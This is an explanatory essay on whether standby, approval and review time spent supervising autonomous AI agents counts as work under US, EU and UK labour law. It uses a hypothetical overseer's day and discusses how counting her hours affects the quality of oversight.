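# Does supervising autonomous AI count as work, and how does the answer affect the quality of oversight?

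## Supervising AI agents, and what it means to count time as work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent may search files, write and run code, send messages and move money before anyone sees a result. An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor AI agents and to correct, approve or stop what they do. Overseers spend much of their time doing nothing that an onlooker would recognise as a task. They watch a screen that shows no problems, wait for a request, or go home and keep a phone within reach in case something goes wrong.

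Labour law has long dealt with whether waiting time counts as work, since many older jobs, like supervising AI agents, consist largely of waiting. The answer depends on why the hours are being counted and on the jurisdiction. Courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom apply different tests. For AI agents the answer also affects safety, because the overseer is a safeguard. An employer that miscounts the overseer's hours may end up with weaker oversight than its procedures require.

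Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They argue that much of this oversight has to happen while the agent is running. People who check only the finished output miss errors, and testing before release leaves gaps because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take. Some of the harms they describe, such as deleting files or making private data public, may be irreversible by the time a reviewer finds them. If they are right, an organisation needs someone present, or at least reachable, during the run.

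*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) says the overseer is usually either an expert in the subject matter or a specialist trained to spot AI failures. Often the overseer is the person using the agent. Mitchell and her co-authors point out that agents ask their users for permission as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. This makes the time spent on oversight harder to count. An accountant who approves an agent's payments between her own tasks is unlikely to log those minutes separately.

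### Four forms of supervision time

Supervision time is all the time an overseer spends on active watching, approval work, standby and later review.

Active watching means continuous attention to a running system. A software developer does it when she follows a coding agent through a change to a live program, ready to interrupt before it deletes the wrong file. Mitchell and colleagues describe the stream she has to follow, which includes the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them and its changing plans. The agent produces all this faster than a person can meaningfully review it. She may touch the keyboard only twice in an hour and still have no attention for anything else.

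Approval work consists of answering an agent's requests for permission or help as they arrive. Payouts.com, for example, sells finance agents that match invoices against purchase orders, carry out payouts and reconcile transactions. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* that the agents can ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. A finance team that tightens these limits will therefore get more requests. Each answer may take only a minute, but when it is needed depends on the agent's progress, not the accountant's schedule.

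An overseer on standby has no task in hand but must stay reachable and respond if something comes up. A call-out is the alarm or request that turns standby into activity. Standby can arise in insurance, for example. After-hours calls to an agency used to go to voicemail for staff to deal with, but AI agents from the firm Liberate now resolve them, according to PYMNTS's *Liberate’s AI Agents Take Over the Insurance Night Shift* (2026). If an agency wanted a human to take over any call the agent could not handle, an employee would need to keep a phone switched on at night, even though it might not ring most nights.

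Later review means checking logs or results after the agent has acted. Faas and colleagues set up a small version of it in workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. An AI system had graded student tests, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The system was a grader, not a long-running agent, but reviewers of agents' logs face the same problem, because the time scheduled for review may bear little relation to the amount of material.

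An overseer moves between these forms several times an hour. They stop watching when a request comes in, look back through the log to answer it, and then go back to waiting. A timesheet doesn't show these changes if it has a single line for "supervision" or records only the overseer's clicks.

### Why the question arises now

Agents increasingly keep working after the people who supervise them have gone home. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a short summary of an essay by Theodor Dimache, lists nine "always-on" products that companies launched or updated in 2026. They run on schedules or triggers without a new instruction from the user, and some can spend money. This news digest shows what vendors now sell, but it is weak evidence of how widely people use these products.

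The tasks that AI agents can complete have also grown longer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, or more than three eight-hour working days. The estimate is based on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. In May, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks.

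The 27-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the work takes a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that METR doesn't publish running times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. If an agent works four times as fast as a skilled person, a 27-hour task takes it six and three-quarter hours. If the overseer starts it at three in the afternoon, it finishes at a quarter to ten at night, well past the end of an ordinary shift.

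Supervision can last all night even when the agent's tasks are short. METR's definition treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By that definition, an agent that takes insurance calls all night is doing many short tasks, but the employee who has to stay reachable for it is still on standby the whole time.

The "half the time" in METR's definition also matters to overseers, because it is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who starts such a task before leaving for the evening may not know which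 kind it is, and the agent may go wrong hours before anyone looks.

Some observers think the benchmark overstates what agents can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. If messy real work is so much harder for agents than tidy test problems, the question of supervision probably becomes more pressing. Supervision takes some time however capable the agent is, but the tasks differ. An agent that can work alone only for short stretches has to come back to a person more often, so the overseer does more approval work, while a more capable agent leaves the overseer with more standby time and a larger log to read afterwards.

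Another complication is that many software developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which METR (2026) found makes it hard to measure how long any single task takes. Total hours are easier to obtain. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. An employer could not plan shifts from that figure, because it doesn't separate time spent giving instructions from time spent waiting for the agent to finish.

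### Ana's day

In a hypothetical case, Ana supervises 12 agents on a shift from 09:00 to 17:00. From 17:00 to 23:00 she must answer her phone within ten minutes, and she answers six requests, which take 5 minutes each. From 23:00 to 08:15 she is on night standby, and two call-outs wake her for 15 minutes each. From 08:15 she reviews the night's logs until the next shift begins at 09:00.

| Period | Form of supervision time | Hours on the clock | Hours of activity |
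|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00–17:00 | Active watching and approval work | 8 | 8 |
| 17:00–23:00 | Standby, with six requests | 6 | 0.5 |
| 23:00–08:15 | Night standby, with two call-outs | 9.25 | 0.5 |
| 08:15–09:00 | Later review | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 24 | 9.75 |

Ana has worked 8 hours if only the shift counts, 9.75 if all activity counts, and 24 if every hour in which she had a duty to her employer counts. Over five such days the totals are 40, 48.75 and 120 hours, so the same week could count as an ordinary full-time week or as one with no free time from Monday morning to Saturday morning.

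The middle figure also has weaknesses, although it looks like a fair compromise. It counts six interruptions spread over an evening the same as one half-hour call at five o'clock, even though the interruptions break up the whole evening and the call leaves most of it intact. It also counts only the time from when Ana picks up the phone until she hangs up, which leaves out the minutes she needs to work out what the agent was doing or to fall asleep again.

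Ana's eight-hour shift also provides less oversight than it appears to. She supervises 12 agents at once (a figure called agents per overseer), so if she divided her attention evenly, each agent would get five minutes of it per hour. If all 12 ran around the clock, that would be 288 agent-hours a day, only 96 of them during her shift. For the other 192, her employer relies on her phone and the log.

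### What the count is for

An hour can count as work for one purpose but not for another. One purpose is to work out pay, and an employer may owe Ana her full wage for an hour, a smaller standby fee or nothing. Another is to apply legal limits on hours and rules on rest. Working time is time that the law counts towards those limits, and a rest period is time that it treats as free from work. Working time can differ from paid time, because a contract can provide a fee for an hour that the law treats as rest, and an hour can count towards a weekly limit without earning the full wage.

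Employers also count hours to plan staffing and keep records. A manager has to know how many people cover the agents at three in the morning, and an investigator may want to know how long the person on duty had been awake. The remaining purpose is to settle who is answerable for a failure. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, someone will ask who was supervising it then.

An hour on call can count as work for staffing and blame but not for pay or rest. Suppose Ana cooks dinner from 20:00 to 21:00 with her phone on the counter, and no request arrives. Her employer may pay her nothing for the hour, and under some rules it may also count as rest. The staffing plan still lists the hour as covered because Ana is assigned to it. If an agent makes a bad payment at 20:40 and the alert reaches her phone, the incident report will probably name her as the overseer on duty.

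This need not be dishonest. Each rule has its own aim, and a legislature may have good reasons to limit hours strictly while leaving standby pay to negotiation. But in practice these aims affect each other. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others: the overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct and the intention to do the job properly. Fatigue undermines the third condition. An employer that holds Ana answerable for a decision at 03:00 is assuming that she met all four. Whether she did depends partly on how many hours she had already put in and how much she had slept. A pay record of eight hours leaves out that information.

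This kind of error is called miscounting, which means recording supervision time as less than, more than or different from what the overseer did. Leaving a quiet hour out of every record is miscounting, because Ana was on standby. Recording the whole night as active watching is also miscounting, because it would suggest to an auditor that she was watching twelve agents while she was asleep. Deciding not to pay for the quiet hour, fair or not, is not miscounting in itself.

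## When waiting counts as work in United States law

The main federal law on wages and hours is the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. It requires employers to pay most employees a minimum wage for every hour worked, and at least one and a half times their regular rate for every hour beyond 40 in a week. Whether Ana's evenings and nights are "hours worked" decides how much overtime her employer owes her. Congress did not define work. The Act provides only that to employ someone includes to "suffer or permit" them to work, which left the courts and the Department of Labor to decide when waiting counts.

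### The fire guards of 1944

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armour & Co. v. Wantock* (1944). Armour ran a soap factory in Chicago and kept its own fire-fighting force there. The men looked after the engines, hoses and sprinklers from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Then they clocked out but stayed in the company's fire hall until 8 the next morning, when they got 24 hours off. At night they slept, cooked, played cards and listened to the radio. Alarms and repairs took less than half an hour a week on average. Armour accepted that it owed wages for that time, but not for the rest of the night.

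The company relied on an earlier opinion in which the Court had described work as physical or mental exertion that the employer controls or requires. Justice Robert Jackson replied that an employer may hire someone to do nothing but wait. "Readiness to serve may be hired, quite as much as service itself," he wrote. He also cited a railway case in which the Court had counted idle hours towards a 16-hour limit on duty, because the crew were under orders and could not leave. The Court upheld a judgment that counted the guards' leisure in the fire hall but excluded their usual hours for sleeping and eating. The guards had not appealed that exclusion, so the Court did not have to rule on it.

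The fire guards also saved Armour about $17,600 a year. Without them, the company would have needed 12 more watchmen to get insurance, because rounds would have had to be made every hour instead of every two hours. An employer saves money in much the same way when it keeps an overseer on standby instead of paying several people to watch screens all night.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a case brought by seven employees of a packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas. They worked ordinary days and had also agreed to spend three and a half to four nights a week in the fire hall or within hailing distance of it. No fire broke out in the period at issue, and alarms were rare. Swift paid the men 50 cents, later 64, for each alarm they answered. The trial judge dismissed their claim because he thought time spent this way could not be work as a matter of law.

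The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and sent the case back. It declined to set a formula, so a trial court has to consider what the parties agreed, how they behaved in practice, what the service was and how the waiting related to it. Waiting is work if the facts show that the employee was "engaged to wait", but not if they show that he "waited to be engaged". One difference Jackson noted from Armour's case was that these men were paid separately for alarms, while Armour's got a fixed weekly wage. An employer that pays Ana per call-out could point to that payment arrangement to argue that it paid only for her answers and that the hours between them were her own.

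### The federal rules on waiting, on-call and sleeping time

The Department of Labor interprets the Act in part 785 of its regulations. The Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Part 785—Hours Worked* (2023) reproduces most of the text. Mondaq's *DOL Proposes to Decodify 450+ FLSA Interpretive Guidance* explains that such interpretive rules do not bind the courts. In July 2025 the Department proposed to remove many of these rules from the federal code but to keep part 785. It withdrew the proposal in October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Addressing Statements of General Policy or Interpretation* (2026).

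Under these rules, a stenographer who reads a book until her boss is ready to dictate is working, and so is a firefighter who plays checkers between alarms. Their idle spells are unpredictable and usually short, so they cannot use the time effectively for their own purposes. Employees are off duty only if the employer tells them in advance that they may leave and need not start again until a definite hour, and the gap is long enough to be useful. A truck driver who reaches New York at noon and has no duties until six is off duty, unless he has to look after the truck until then. An agreement not to pay for waiting time does not change whether it counts as work.

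Whether on-call time counts as work depends mainly on where employees have to be. According to *On-call time* in the eCFR, they are working if they have to stay on the employer's premises, or so close that they cannot use the time effectively for themselves. They are not working if they only have to leave word where the company can reach them.

The rules for sleep depend on the length of the duty. On a duty of less than 24 hours, every hour counts as work, even if the employer provides a bed. On a duty of 24 hours or more, the employer and employee may agree to exclude meals and up to eight hours of sleep from working time, provided that the employer supplies adequate sleeping facilities and the employee can usually sleep through the night. Time spent answering a call to duty still counts as work, and if calls keep the employee from getting at least five hours' sleep, the whole night counts.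 A 23-hour duty can therefore contain more working time than a 24-hour one.

The old job closest to Ana's night is probably operating a telephone switchboard from home. The Department accepts any reasonable agreement about the operator's hours that takes the facts into account, because she can ordinarily eat, sleep and go about her private life.

The rules also cover work that nobody asked for. If Ana checks on her agents at ten at night out of worry, and her employer knows or has reason to believe that she does, the time counts as work. A policy against it is not enough, because management must also enforce it. An agent's log usually records when a person approved or stopped something, so an employer would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

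### The withdrawn bulletin on "active" time

Many employers measure working time with software that counts keystrokes, mouse clicks or time in front of a camera, and labels an employee "active" or "idle". *Wage Against the Machine* (Kelley, 2023) warned that such tools can miss time people spend thinking, reading a printout or taking a work call on a walk. It also pointed out that the Department's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the Act, had not yet addressed AI.

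In *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace*, Looman (2024), then head of the Wage and Hour Division, told field staff that measures of an employee's activity do not determine whether time counts as hours worked. The test is still whether the employer suffered or permitted the employee to work. The guidance also covers employees who wait for software to assign their next task, such as hotel housekeepers whose system sends them to a room when a guest checks out. If they have to stay near their workstation and have no set time to resume work, they are generally engaged to wait, which means the waiting counts as hours worked.

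Both points apply well to overseers. The developer who actively watches for an hour but touches her keyboard only twice may look idle for most of that time. An accountant who sits at her desk until an agent needs a payment approved is in much the same position as the housekeeper.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletins* now lists the bulletin as withdrawn, because the Department had issued it under an executive order on AI that a later order revoked in January 2025. That reason does not concern the bulletin's reading of wage law, and the rules Looman relied on remain. eCFR's *Application of Principles* still listed the sections on waiting, on-call and sleeping time in August 2026. Two bulletins on telework also remain on the Department's list, including one from 2020 on employers' duty to use reasonable diligence in tracking teleworkers' hours. An employer that pays Ana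 only for her "active" minutes therefore runs much the same legal risk as before, though her lawyer can no longer cite the bulletin as the Department's current view. In *Skidmore* the Court said that the weight of such guidance depends on its reasoning and consistency.

The Department has since issued several opinion letters, which apply the Act to facts that someone has submitted. One from May 2026 answers a hospital employee's question but is also useful to overseers. Duane Morris' *Department of Labor Clarifies Compensability of Pre-Shift Work* (2026) lists the letter's subjects, including work before a shift, waiting at time clocks and the limits on disregarding small amounts of time. Mastagni Law's *DOL Issues New Opinion Letters* (2026) calls the letter a major win for employees, since employers cannot ignore minutes of required work merely because they fall outside the official shift.

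Other 2026 letters also dealt with familiar situations. In January the Department counted pre-shift roll-call time towards overtime, according to Mondaq's *Four DOL Opinion Letters Clarify FLSA Exemptions for Minimum Pay, Bonuses, Duties*. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) later addressed midday travel between home and office. Littler's *DOL Confirms Time Walking to and from Break Area Might Be Part* reports that the Department also found that an hour's unpaid meal break stays unpaid even if employees spend part of it walking to the break area. None of these letters is about supervising software after hours, so a dispute over Ana's evenings would have to rely on older cases about pagers and telephones.

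### On call at home

The on-call rule does not settle a wide range of cases between the guard who sleeps in the fire hall and the employee who only leaves a phone number. Federal appeals courts decide these cases by asking how much the duty restricts the employee's personal life. They consider how quickly the employee has to respond, how often calls come, how far the employee may travel and whether colleagues can easily trade shifts. They may also look at what the employee managed to do while on call, and no single factor is decisive.

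Two 1991 decisions reached different results on almost the same response time. In *Renfro v. City of Emporia*, firefighters in Kansas had to be back at the station within 20 minutes of a call, and the city called them back three to five times in an average 24-hour period. The court counted their waiting as work. In *Bright v. Houston Northwest Medical Center*, a technician who repaired hospital equipment also had to arrive within about 20 minutes, and he had to stay sober and carry a beeper, but he was called only a few times a week. The court did not count his waiting as work, even though he had been on call for most of a year without relief.

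If frequency matters this much, an employer can change the legal status of standby without changing the work schedule. Tightening an agent's preset limits leads to more requests, and at some point the waiting between them may become working time too.

### California's stricter line

States may protect employees more than federal law does, and California does so for on-call workers. The main case is *Mendiola v. CPS Security Solutions* (2015), in which the state's Supreme Court ruled for security guards on construction sites, according to FindLaw's summary. The guards patrolled for eight hours on weekdays and 16 on weekends, and were on call for another eight hours each day, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Each guard had signed an agreement that CPS would pay for on-call time only when the guard investigated something.

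This resembles the arrangement in which Ana's employer pays only for the minutes she is active. The guards spent their on-call hours in on-site trailers and could mostly do as they liked, but KMTG, another law firm, notes that they could not have children, pets or alcohol there. The court held that CPS had to pay for all these hours, including sleep.

Warren and Emmert's *No Lullaby for Employers* explains that California counts time as work when the employee is under the employer's control, even if the employee is not actively doing the job. The court also refused to let employers and employees agree to exclude sleep time, which federal rules allow on shifts of 24 hours or more. Fenwick & West's *On Premises, On-Call Time Compensable; Sleep Time Not Excluded* notes that the court emphasized that California law protects employees more than federal law does.

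Jim Newman, the general counsel of CPS, objected that the guards had chosen to live in the trailers and that CPS now had to pay them overtime or double time for hours they spent asleep or on personal activities. His complaint has some force, since a free trailer may be worth a good deal to a guard. But CPS also benefited from those hours, because it had a person on the site all night.

A second California case, *Augustus v. ABM Security Services* (2016), concerned rest breaks. Guards had to keep their radios or pagers on during their ten-minute breaks in case someone needed them. The state's Supreme Court held that these were not rest breaks, even if no call came, because an employer has to give up control over how employees spend the time. Under federal rules, the radio would make little difference because breaks of up to about 20 minutes already count as paid time. In California, however,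 Ana's employer would not meet its duty to give her a rest break if she had to listen for alerts during it.

### Ana's hours

Ana's eight-hour shift is working time under any of these tests, including the minutes when all 12 agents run smoothly. Lunch counts too if she eats at her screen. Her employer could exclude lunch only by freeing her from all duties, ordinarily for at least 30 minutes.

The morning review also counts as work. Her employer requires it every day, and it takes 45 minutes. Employers may disregard small amounts of time only when they are uncertain periods of a few seconds or minutes that cannot practically be recorded. The employer must therefore also count her five-minute answers in the evening, which add up to half an hour a day. A federal court held in 1955 that even ten minutes a day was not trivial. The two call-outs at night count too.

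At $40 an hour, her overtime rate is $60. Her activity adds up to 48.75 hours over the five days, so she earns $525 for 8.75 hours of overtime. The table shows what the contestable hours would add.

| Part of Ana's week | Hours | Overtime pay | Does it count under federal law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day shifts | 40 | None | Yes |
| Morning reviews | 3.75 | $225 | Yes |
| Evening requests | 2.5 | $150 | Yes |
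| Night call-outs | 2.5 | $150 | Yes |
| Waiting in the evening | 27.5 | $1,650 | Contestable |
| Waiting or sleeping at night | 43.75 | $2,625 | Probably not |
| Total | 120 | $4,800 | |

The evenings are the most open to dispute. Ana gets one request an hour on average, far more than the firefighters in Emporia did. Six requests divide the evening into seven gaps averaging 47 minutes, and she never knows when a gap will end. But she can answer from a restaurant and return to dinner five minutes later, while the firefighters had to drive to the station. A court would probably consider what answering involves. If she can approve a payment with one tap, she is largely free to spend the evening as she likes. Her claim is much stronger if she has to open a laptop and read the agent's log, because then she cannot go far from a desk.

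Her claim to the nights is weaker. She is at home in her own bed, and two call-outs of 15 minutes leave her eight and three-quarter hours free, so her position is much like that of the operator with the switchboard at home. More frequent calls would strengthen her claim. The five-hour sleep rule applies to people on duty for 24 hours or more, and it is unclear whether a court would count Ana among them, but a record of nights with less than five hours' sleep would still help her show that she could not use the time for herself. If her employer made her sleep in its operations room instead, *Mendiola* would give her a strong claim to the whole night in California, regardless of her contract.

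An employer can count standby as working time and still pay less for it than for active watching. Employer and employee may agree on a lower rate for a different kind of work, as Looman noted, and overtime then depends on the weighted average of the rates. Suppose all 120 hours counted and Ana's contract set a rate of $10 an hour for waiting. She would earn $2,662.50 in straight pay, an average of about $22.19 an hour. Adding half of that average for each of the 80 overtime hours brings the week to $3,550, compared with $6,400 if the base rate were $40 for every hour.

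### Long weeks and exempt staff

Even if all of Ana's hours counted as work, the Act would not entitle her to a night off. For most adult workers, it requires higher pay for long hours but sets no maximum. Her employer would comply with the overtime rule if it paid her $6,400 for the 120-hour week. European law limits working hours, as do separate American rules for pilots, reactor operators and train crews, but no such federal limit applies to a general employer of AI overseers.

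Many overseers may not be entitled to overtime. K&L Gates' *Navigating FLSA Overtime Exemptions in AI-Integrated Positions* (2025) explains that executive, administrative and professional employees are exempt if they receive a salary of at least $684 a week and their duties meet certain tests. Ana's 40 hours at $40 come to $1,600, well above the minimum. If her employer paid this as a salary and her duties qualified, it would owe her the same amount whether she worked 40, 48.75 or 120 hours. Federal rules would not require it to record her daily hours either, so it might have no record that could show she was overtired.

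It is debatable whether Ana's duties meet the test for an exemption. The administrative exemption requires employees to use discretion and independent judgment on significant matters. The executive exemption requires authority over personnel. Her 12 AI agents are not personnel, so supervising them does not qualify her as an executive, regardless of their number.

Kelley argues that AI tools may reduce the discretion, authority and creativity on which some overtime exemptions depend, so that employees who were exempt could claim overtime. K&L Gates gives the example of a laboratory scientist who used to interpret raw data and now starts from a diagnostic system's findings. She may no longer be exempt if she mostly confirms those findings from a checklist, but she is still using expert judgment if she overrides the system when it misreads rare disease markers. Courts look at what an employee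 actually does, so her job title does not determine whether she is exempt. Both works warn employers about a risk, but neither shows that courts have begun to reclassify overseers.

K&L Gates advises employers to check whether staff have real authority to interpret or override AI outputs, or merely monitor them. That authority is also one of the conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues adopted. An overseer who can only click "approve" has a good claim to overtime but contributes little to safety. An overseer with the knowledge and power to stop an agent is more likely to be exempt from overtime, and if she is, her employer can lengthen her standby without paying her more.

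## When standby counts as working time in European and UK law

American federal law would let Ana's employer buy all 120 hours of her week at overtime rates. The European Union's Working Time Directive, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex lists as *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), would forbid this whatever the employer paid, because it limits hours to protect workers' health and safety. EU member countries must write the directive's minimum standards into their own law and may protect workers more strictly.

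The Directive classes all of an employee's time as either working time or rest. Working time is any period in which the employee is working, at the employer's disposal and carrying out his activity or duties. Any other period is a rest period. Standby has no category of its own, and a proposal to create one failed. An hour that Ana spends watching television with her phone beside her therefore counts entirely as working time or entirely as rest.

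### The limits on hours

An employee may work no more than 48 hours a week on average, including overtime. Countries may let employers calculate the average over four months, and in some cases over six or twelve. In every 24 hours the employee must get at least 11 consecutive hours of rest. Once a week the employee must get a longer rest of 35 hours, which countries may cut to 24 where technical or organisational conditions justify it. A working day of more than six hours must include a break, but the Directive leaves its length to collective agreements and national law.

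Stricter rules protect night workers, such as people whose normal working day includes at least three hours at night. Their normal hours may not exceed an average of eight per 24-hour period. If the work involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain, they may not work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period that includes night work.

Countries may also let employees agree individually to work more than 48 hours a week, as long as employers do not penalise those who refuse. The United Kingdom allows this under its Working Time Regulations 1998, which put the EU rules into British law and remained in force after it left the Union. Workers who opt out still have the right to 11 hours of rest a day and one full day off a week, which limits them to six 13-hour days, or 78 hours a week.

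Article 13 of the Directive covers the content of work as well as its length. Employers who organise work in a certain pattern must take account of the principle of adapting work to the worker, in particular to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. The article mentions breaks as one way to do this. Both descriptions could fit overseers, because active watching is monotonous when nothing goes wrong and the agents set the pace of approval work.

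According to *The 'Humanisation of Work' Principle* (Helme, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the Directive means, has never interpreted the principle in Article 13. Helme argues that it obliges employers to fit the organisation of work to human needs and to let workers contribute to the design. Her case studies are platform work, warehouses and hospital scheduling, where software increasingly sets schedules and the pace of work. The argument extends easily to a person who has to respond whenever an AI agent requests input. But without a ruling, an employer cannot work out from Article 13 how many breaks it must give an overseer.

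### From the hospital to the home

The Court first addressed on-call time in *SIMAP* (2000), which concerned doctors in primary care teams in Spain. They normally worked from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. and, every 11 days, were on call from 3 p.m. until 8 the next morning. The Court held that all on-call time spent at the health centre was working time. When the doctors only had to be reachable, they could manage their time with fewer constraints, so only the time they spent actually providing care counted.

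In *Jaeger* (2003), a German hospital gave its on-call doctor a room with a bed, where he could sleep when he wasn't needed. The Court still counted the whole duty as working time, because he had to stay where his employer put him, away from his family and friends. Under the American rules described earlier, an employer can sometimes agree with its staff not to count sleep during a long duty as work, but the Directive allows no such agreement for a doctor who has to sleep at the hospital.

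European Commission guidance (Official Journal of the European Union, 2023) explains the Court's reading. The English definition of working time requires that the worker "is working", but the French version requires only that he is "au travail", or at work. The Court therefore considers where the employee has to be, not how hard he works or how much he produces. *Dellas* (2005) concerned a teacher in a residential home for disabled young people. The Court rejected a French system that counted on-call hours at a reduced ratio, because the system did not ensure that staff stayed within the Directive's limits. Under that ruling, an employer cannot comply by recording three hours of Ana's standby as one.

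*Matzak* (2018) extended working time to include standby at home. Rudy Matzak, a volunteer firefighter in Nivelles, Belgium, could stay at home during his evening and weekend duties but had to reach the station within eight minutes of a call. The Court held that this was working time because such a short limit left him little opportunity to pursue his own interests.

Two judgments of March 2021 dealt with looser arrangements. According to the British law firm Lewis Silkin, *Radiotelevizija Slovenija* concerned a technician who looked after television transmitters in the Slovenian mountains. He worked from noon to midnight. From 6 a.m. to noon he was on standby, which meant he had to be reachable by phone and able to return within an hour. One of the sites was too remote for him to travel home each day and had little to do nearby, and he slept in accommodation there.

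In *Stadt Offenbach am Main*, a German firefighter had 20 minutes to reach the town boundary in uniform, in a service vehicle with priority over other traffic. His standby lasted from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m. on weekdays and up to 62 hours on weekends. He had to respond 20 times in 126 standby periods over three years.

The Court left both outcomes to the national courts but gave them a test to apply. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 35/21* (2021), standby is working time in its entirety only if the constraints very significantly affect the worker's ability to manage his free time. Difficulties that come from nature or from the worker's own choices do not count, so the Slovenian technician could not rely on the lack of entertainment on the mountain, even though he was there for his job. This is probably the part of the case law least generous to workers,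 because an employer may benefit from a constraint that it did not formally impose.

Later that year the Court applied the same test to breaks in *Dopravní podnik hl. m. Prahy*. A firefighter employed by Prague's public transport company had to be ready to leave within two minutes if a call came during his meal breaks. The Court held that the breaks were working time, and added that unpredictable interruptions can restrict a worker further by keeping him on permanent alert.

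The last case of 2021, *MG v Dublin City Council*, shows that a short response time does not always make standby working time. A part-time firefighter's standby counted as rest even though he had to reach his station within ten minutes at most. He only had to attend 75 per cent of call-outs, he could go where he liked while he waited, and the council let him earn a second income as a taxi driver. Mercer's *EU court clarifies standby time under working time directive* reports that the Court found that, given these freedoms, the system did not place him under major constraints.

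### What a court has to decide

The whole standby period is working time, including the hours in which nothing happens, if the constraints on the employee "objectively and very significantly" limit their free use of the time. Otherwise, only the work actually done counts. Only constraints imposed by the employer, the law or a collective agreement are relevant to this test.

According to the Official Journal of the European Union, an entire standby period normally counts as working time if the employee must respond within a few minutes, or if calls are frequent and the work they require takes a non-negligible amount of time. Even then, a court has to consider how much freedom the employer leaves the employee. A duty to carry special equipment or a penalty for a late response strengthens the employee's claim, while permission to ignore some calls or take another job weakens it. If the required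 response time is short enough, the period counts as working time even when calls are rare.

The design of the software can therefore affect whether a remote overseer's standby counts as working time. If Ana has to stay at home because her employer allows access to the agents only from there, a court should take that into account, but not if she has to stay there because she chose to live in a village with a poor mobile signal.

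No fixed response time separates working time from rest. Eight minutes was too short in *Matzak* and ten was acceptable in Dublin, but the difference in how freely the workers could use their time mattered far more than the two extra minutes. All these workers had to travel to a place or be ready for a vehicle to collect them. An overseer who only has to open an app can respond much faster with less disruption to her evening, so a five-minute limit may restrict Ana less than a 20-minute limit restricts a firefighter.

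The most recent standby ruling appears to be the Court of Justice of the European Union's *NI v Republika Hrvatska* (2025). NI, a deputy public prosecutor in Pula, Croatia, worked from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and was also on standby, sometimes at home. During standby, police officers could telephone her at any hour and ask her to go straight to the scene of a fatal accident. Her employer disregarded all her on-call hours when calculating her daily and weekly rest, even those she spent working. The Court thought she could not really leave home and pursue her own interests, but left the Croatian court to check the facts. Three judges decided the case without an Advocate General's opinion, the independent advice the Court obtains when a case raises a new point of law. The judgment confirms the 2021 test without changing it.

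*STAS-IV*, a case summary by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes another ruling from that month, on Spanish conservation workers who rode in a company vehicle to nature sites from a base their employer had chosen. The Court counted the journeys as working time because the employer controlled them so closely, even though the workers were only passengers. The ruling again shows that time can count as work when workers are inactive.

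### The same night under pay law

The Directive does not set pay for standby. The EU treaties leave pay to the member countries, and the Court has recognised only one exception, for pay during annual leave. The Slovenian technician received 20 per cent of his basic salary for standby. If all of his standby had counted as working time, his employer would have had to include every hour in the working-time limits, but EU law would not have required it to pay his full rate for those hours. ADVANT Beiten's *ECJ*, a German law firm's post on the 2021 judgments, makes the same point in its title.

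The two counts can differ widely in British law. Ten days after the Court's rulings on the technician and the firefighter, the UK Supreme Court decided *Royal Mencap Society v Tomlinson-Blake* (2021). Claire Tomlinson-Blake was a care worker who slept at the home of two vulnerable men from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. She had to keep a "listening ear" and get up if they needed help, which happened six times in 16 months. Her employer, the charity Mencap, paid her a flat sum of about £29 a night.

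The Supreme Court held that she had no right to the minimum wage for the whole night. Under the minimum wage regulations, a worker who has an arrangement to sleep at or near the workplace counts as working only when she is awake for the purpose of working. But the same nine hours would be working time under the Directive, because she had to be in a particular house all night, as the doctor in *Jaeger* had to be in his hospital. The minimum wage rules on time spent available for work also exclude workers who are at home. In Britain, Ana's employer would therefore not owe her the minimum wage for her quiet hours, even if all of them counted towards the 48-hour limit.

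German law distinguishes three grades of readiness. *Arbeitsbereitschaft* is relaxed but wakeful attention at the workplace, when the employee must notice for herself that there is something to do. *Bereitschaftsdienst* is on-call duty at a place the employer chooses, where she may sleep until someone calls her. In *Rufbereitschaft* she may choose where to be, as long as she can be reached and can start work in time. The first two grades count as working time, but in the third only the work itself counts.

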